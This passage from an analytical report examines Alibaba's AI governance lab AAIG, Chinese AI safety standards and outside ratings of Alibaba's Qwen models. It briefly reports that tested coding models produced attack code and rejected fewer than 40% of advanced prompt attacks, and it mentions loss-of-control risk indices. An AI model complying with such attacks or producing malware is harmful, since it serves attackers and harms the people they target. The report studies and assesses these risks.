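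AAIG would have been well qualified to help, since S-Eval and Strata-Sword test models against the same kind of attack. But Concordia AI names only Ant, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent as Chinese companies that contributed to this standard and a companion one. The academy's next standard covers supply chain security for language models. *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft* (Chen and Feng, 2024), a news report on that standard, mentions Ant, Tencent, Baidu, Microsoft, Google and Meta, but not Alibaba.

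The academy cannot bind Chinese companies, so Ant's leading role there does not amount to influence over Chinese regulation.

### How the rules create work for AAIG

In February 2024 TC260 published a forerunner of the national standard. It was a supporting document for the interim measures on generative AI that CAC and six other bodies had issued in 2023, as SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* explains. Developers had to check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 96% had to pass. In the smallest permitted sample, the number of failures could not exceed

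4,000 × (1 − 0.96) = 160.

The standard now in force keeps these figures but applies them separately to each type of data. A developer that trains a model on text, images, audio and video therefore needs four samples, or at least 16,000 manual checks. Software must also check at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% of the items checked must pass. The standard also sets tests for the finished model.

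| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable | 160 of each type |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
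| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | no more than 5% refused | 15 |

Most of these numbers come from an appendix of reference methods, though the 90% pass mark for answers is also in the main text. The main text requires more than the appendix in one respect. Developers must filter all their training data before using it, and must reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or harmful. They must also screen what users type. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

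People cannot read whole training sets or every message to a popular chatbot, so developers need software to screen them. The standard suggests keyword lists and classifiers, models that sort content into categories. Its appendix recommends at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a classifier that covers all 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion of the state to leaking trade secrets.

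AAIG's guardrail model, YuFeng-XGuard, is a classifier of this sort. Its categories differ from the standard's, but customers can add missing ones to the full-size version.

The two refusal tests make a crude filter less useful. A developer that blocked every sensitive word could pass the first but would fail the second, which includes acceptable questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. This probably helps to explain the pre-approved answers in the report with CESI, which let a chatbot respond to a delicate question without refusing or improvising. The tests also give AAIG a reason to build filters that let harmless questions through.

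How much business AAIG has gained from these rules is unknown. Developers can write their own filters or use a rival product such as the Qwen team's Qwen3Guard. AAIG's Green Net service was screening content for business customers by 2021, so the rules enlarged an existing market.

Alibaba's role in drafting the standard is hard to infer from its commercial interests. Looser rules would make Qwen cheaper to develop, while stricter ones would help Alibaba sell screening services. Almost any version of the standard would have benefited some part of the company, so a provision that benefits Alibaba is poor evidence that Alibaba proposed it.

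### TC260's new working group

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group, WG9, to take over most of its AI safety work. No company holds a leading post in the group. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and the four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

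Ordinary membership is open to a wider range of organisations, and AI Safety in China reports that Concordia AI itself has joined. Alibaba may well be a member, given its work on earlier TC260 standards, but it is not publicly known whether it has joined or whether AAIG has any role.

A seat in WG9 could matter more than helping to draft one standard, because the group will propose which AI safety standards China should write. WG9 will start from TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies the risks of AI and recommends countermeasures. TC260 published the framework in September 2024, a list of planned standards in January 2025, and version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. By April 2026 it had not updated the list to match version 2.0, and Concordia AI expected this to be one of WG9's first tasks. AAIG is not known to have contributed to any version of the framework.

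TC260's six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026 include agents and, more promisingly for AAIG, guardrails. A guardrail standard would probably have to specify which risks a filter must recognise, how many mistakes it may make and how far a customer may change its rules. AAIG has worked on all three questions for XGuard and has published test results that a drafting group could use.

Shanghai AI Lab, which Zhou directs, has released another guardrail that could serve as a model for a standard, called AgentDoG. It examines an AI agent's whole series of actions and identifies where a failure began, whereas XGuard judges requests and answers. If TC260 concentrates on agents, AgentDoG may be the more useful model. Some versions of AgentDoG are built on Alibaba's Qwen models, so a Chinese guardrail standard could rely indirectly on Alibaba's technology even if nobody from AAIG helps to write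 it.

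## How have outside analysts judged AAIG and Alibaba?

Outside analysts have written a good deal about Alibaba but almost nothing about AAIG. They give the company some credit for describing its safety methods but criticise it for neglecting severe risks. They base these judgments on company reports, Alibaba's disclosures and the behaviour of Qwen models, none of which directly measures the lab's work.

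### Concordia AI's verdicts

The most detailed judgements come from Concordia AI in Beijing, which is independent of Alibaba but takes part in Chinese AI governance. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI disclosed that it had earned consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It says its dealings with those companies had nothing to do with the report and that it takes no government money. It also held a senior expert post on AIIA's safety committee. These ties probably give it better access than most analysts have, but also a reason to soften its criticism.

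In its first report, in October 2023, Concordia AI wrote that Chinese labs had "largely adopted a passive approach" to governing frontier risk, according to the summary reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. By May 2024 it still considered companies' ethics practices largely opaque, but it saw a growing understanding of frontier risk in reports by Alibaba and Tencent. It credited Alibaba as a company, for a policy report rather than for engineering.

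The 2024 report also contains a more systematic measure. Concordia AI collected frontier safety papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that had substantial Chinese authorship, and recorded each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the research. It counted a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers was in one of those positions on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified. The report's text names ten, including ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia, and none of those ten belongs to Alibaba.

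This test favours groups with a senior researcher who publishes often, so a company could employ many safety engineers and still miss the list. AAIG's *Oyster-I*, *Strata-Sword* and XGuard all appeared too late to count. The 2023 list had 13 groups, but the summary of that edition does not name them. Alibaba's absence in 2024 is a poor guide to the 2025 and 2026 editions, since AAIG had begun to put its name on papers about language models by then.

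In AI Safety in China, Concordia AI later praised the safety chapter that Alibaba wrote with CESI in 2025 for its "rare transparency" about a major Chinese developer's technical practice. It found that many of the methods, such as red-teaming, resembled those of Western companies. But most of the practices were meant to comply with Chinese rules, and the chapter did not discuss catastrophic risks.

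Different people probably wrote the two Alibaba documents, which would make the 2024 and 2025 verdicts compatible. Alibaba has researchers who work on frontier safety, but the best example of their work comes from outside AAIG. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes a DAMO Academy paper on how a weak model could supervise a strong one. Having two strong models debate helped the weak model give better feedback during the strong model's training. One co-author, Fei Huang, had also worked on *CValues*.

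### The dispute over the AIIA commitments

Alibaba was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed AIIA's safety commitments in December 2024. Analysts disagree about whether these commitments brought Chinese companies closer to Western companies.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the Chinese firms' commitments with those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. He found similar and sometimes identical wording on red-teaming, openness about models' abilities and the creation of safety structures. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes the two sets of promises as close matches.

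Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. As a precedent, he cited China's launch of its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk. In his view, Chinese officials often restate a foreign idea in domestic terms before they accept the foreign version. He also noted that an AIIA pledge from around 2020 had foreshadowed Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

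He conceded some differences. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, which are dangers a company decides in advance not to accept, and on what the company will do if a model approaches them. The Chinese text puts less weight on red lines and more on data and infrastructure security. It also has a clause on safety measures for open-source projects, which matters for Alibaba because it develops Qwen.

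The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, replied in July 2025. It supported dialogue on catastrophic risk but warned that the Communist Party's goals limit what companies and scientists can do. It also argued that parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This is easy to miss because the Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security, and official standards that use the term also require political control of what models say.

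Good evidence supports this warning, including the political risks listed in the national standard for generative AI. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT itself has concluded that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites tests in which leading Chinese models, when asked about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan or Xi Jinping, refused to answer, answered evasively or repeated official positions.

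Singer argues from the wording of the promises, while the China Media Project focused more on what the state means by safety. Both can be right, because a company can keep a promise to red-team its models by testing for bomb recipes, political dissent or both. AAIG's XGuard screens for weapons and "social disruption". Chinese testing has since moved somewhat towards Singer's position. Concordia AI reports that CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026.

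### Has Alibaba kept its promises?

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. The commitments have no enforcement mechanism, and Alibaba does not appear to have published a reply, so analysts have to infer its compliance from other disclosures, most of them Alibaba's own.

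| Promise | Public evidence | Part of Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety teams | Several teams exist, some older than the promise | AAIG, Alibaba Cloud and others |
| Safety and security testing | Simulated attacks before release; the S-Eval test set | Unnamed unit; very probably AAIG for S-Eval |
| Data security | Privacy review before new apps launch in mainland China | Company as a whole |
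| Infrastructure security | Security experts can veto a project's design | Alibaba Cloud |
| Transparency and outside oversight | The safety chapter with CESI | Company as a whole |
| Frontier safety research, especially on agents and robots | Paper on supervising stronger models; OpenSandbox for confining agents | DAMO Academy; unnamed unit for OpenSandbox |

Alibaba can point to something for every promise, but this doesn't show that signing changed its behaviour, because AAIG had already existed for more than three years. Its evidence is weakest on transparency. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades AI companies, found that Alibaba Cloud had no published safety framework. Such a document would list the risks the company tests for and describe what it would do if a model proved dangerous. The AIIA commitments do not clearly require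 one, although CAICT cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks when it encouraged signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk.

### Tests of Alibaba's models

CAICT's July 2025 assessment of coding models covered 15 open-source models, nine of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT tested them on writing code from a description, rewriting existing code and explaining code. It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as producing malware.

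CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the mildest grade. In tests of writing code from a description, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

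CAICT anonymised most of the results, as ChinAI points out, so the percentages cannot be assigned to Alibaba. The ratings do allow a minimum, however. CAICT placed 11 models in the medium and high categories, and only six of the 15 came from other companies. At least

11 − 6 = 5

of the nine Qwen models must therefore have received a medium or high rating. The two high-risk models could both have been Alibaba's, or neither.

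Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives each model a Risk Index, on which a higher number means more danger. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* presents results from the platform's first version, in 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest index recorded had risen in all four areas covered: by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Qwen's index rose early and then fell, at least for cyberattacks, while the indexes of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

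Concordia AI launched version 2.0 in July 2026 and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. That finding covers the field as a whole and does not show Qwen's own risk level. In May, Concordia AI had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stalled. AAIG's filters address misuse, but no evidence links the improvement to the lab.

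*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assesses how China's advanced AI threatens American national security. By that measure, a more capable Qwen model could be a greater threat even if Alibaba had improved its safeguards. The assessment is therefore a poor guide to how well Alibaba governs its AI, and an even poorer guide to AAIG.

### The AI Safety Index

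The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of individual models. Seven reviewers used 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, scoring 0.87 out of 4.3. It came sixth of nine companies, just behind Z.ai on 0.88 and ahead of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all failed.

| Area | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
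| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, which include safety benchmarks, watermarking and privacy. The institute noted its "stronger-than-expected" benchmark results and credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. Its failing grades were for testing dangerous capabilities and planning how to control highly advanced AI. This fits Concordia AI's view that Alibaba concentrates on what Chinese regulators require. The institute was harsher, calling complete deference to government guidance on existential safety "complete passivity". It gave Z.ai and DeepSeek the same advice, so the criticism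 is as much about Chinese developers in general as about Alibaba.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Alibaba Cloud a score of 0.98 and ranked it last of eight companies. In the 2026 edition, its rank improved but its score fell. Neither change means much, because the 2026 edition added Mistral to the ranking and two indicators to the scoring, on safety incidents and military use.

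The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba may therefore do more than the index recorded. But Z.ai did answer and scored only 0.01 points higher, so the missing survey is unlikely to explain most of Alibaba's low score.

### Why these scores are weak evidence about AAIG

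Most of these tests examine a model, while AAIG's best-known product, XGuard, works outside the model. Suppose someone asks Qwen for malware. If Qwen refuses, the credit probably belongs to the people who trained it. If Qwen complies and XGuard blocks the answer, the customer is protected, but Qwen would still fail a test of the model alone. Such tests are reasonable because anyone can run an open-source model without Alibaba's filters, but they leave out much of AAIG's work.

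AAIG could still affect Qwen's scores indirectly. If the Qwen team used S-Eval to find weaknesses and then trained the model to fix them, its later scores might improve. No outside test separates that contribution from the Qwen team's own work, or from the effect of a larger model and better data. A more useful experiment would send Qwen the same dangerous and harmless requests with and without XGuard, and count how many of each were blocked.

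The AI Safety Index credits Alibaba with a "two-layered" strategy, in which the Qwen team handles safety at the model level and an Alibaba security team provides the second layer. AAIG may be part of that second layer, but the index's summary does not name it.

### Why do analysts so rarely name AAIG?

The clearest outside references to AAIG by name are notices of its launch in July 2021, one in English from Synced and one in Chinese from a Hong Kong broker. Neither evaluates the lab's work. Concordia AI's 2024 report and its account of the CESI chapter both credit Alibaba without naming AAIG. A headline in another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter also mentions only the company, referring to "Alibaba's foray into generative AI governance".

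Language is a weak explanation. AAIG's main papers on language models are in English, and both Concordia AI and ChinAI work from Chinese sources.

The way Alibaba presents its work explains more, since neither the S-Eval paper nor the company's 2026 sustainability report names the lab. *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (Deng, 2024), which sets out controls covering everything from a model's training to the spread of its output, credits only "Alibaba" on its title slide. Analysts do name corporate units when they can identify them. Concordia AI, for example, has named WeChat AI, DAMO Academy and ByteDance's Responsible AI team. An analyst who read the S-Eval paper in 2024 would have had no obvious reason to mention AAIG.

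Alibaba's public expert on AI governance, Fu Hongyu, also works outside AAIG, at AliResearch. According to the University of Hong Kong, he holds posts at two Chinese universities, and his reports include *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI*. The title is very close to AAIG's own name. Foreign researchers looking for Alibaba's view on regulation are more likely to find Fu than an engineer who builds filters.

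The Future of Life Institute grades developers, while CAICT and Concordia AI test their models. Researchers who study frontier safety in China have also paid attention to new national bodies such as the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the association's launch a critical sign of where the country's safety debate was heading. Concordia AI lists universities, state-backed laboratories and government-linked think tanks as its founding members, but no companies.

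AAIG's focus on content security is only part of the answer. It keeps the lab out of discussions about biological weapons or loss of control, but Concordia AI's collection of safety papers includes work on jailbreaks, which AAIG has studied repeatedly. AAIG's papers may also be hard to notice among so many. Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 AI safety papers a month by mid-2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

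Analysts may also overlook AAIG because it has had little influence, but their silence could also mean that its ideas reached regulators under Alibaba's name. Concordia AI's coverage provides limited evidence about AAIG's influence. Concordia follows Chinese standards closely and noticed that Ant's employees had written most of an international standard, so it would probably have noticed if Alibaba had led a major safety standard. It would have been much less likely to notice an AAIG engineer who supplied test questions or technical advice to a drafting group.
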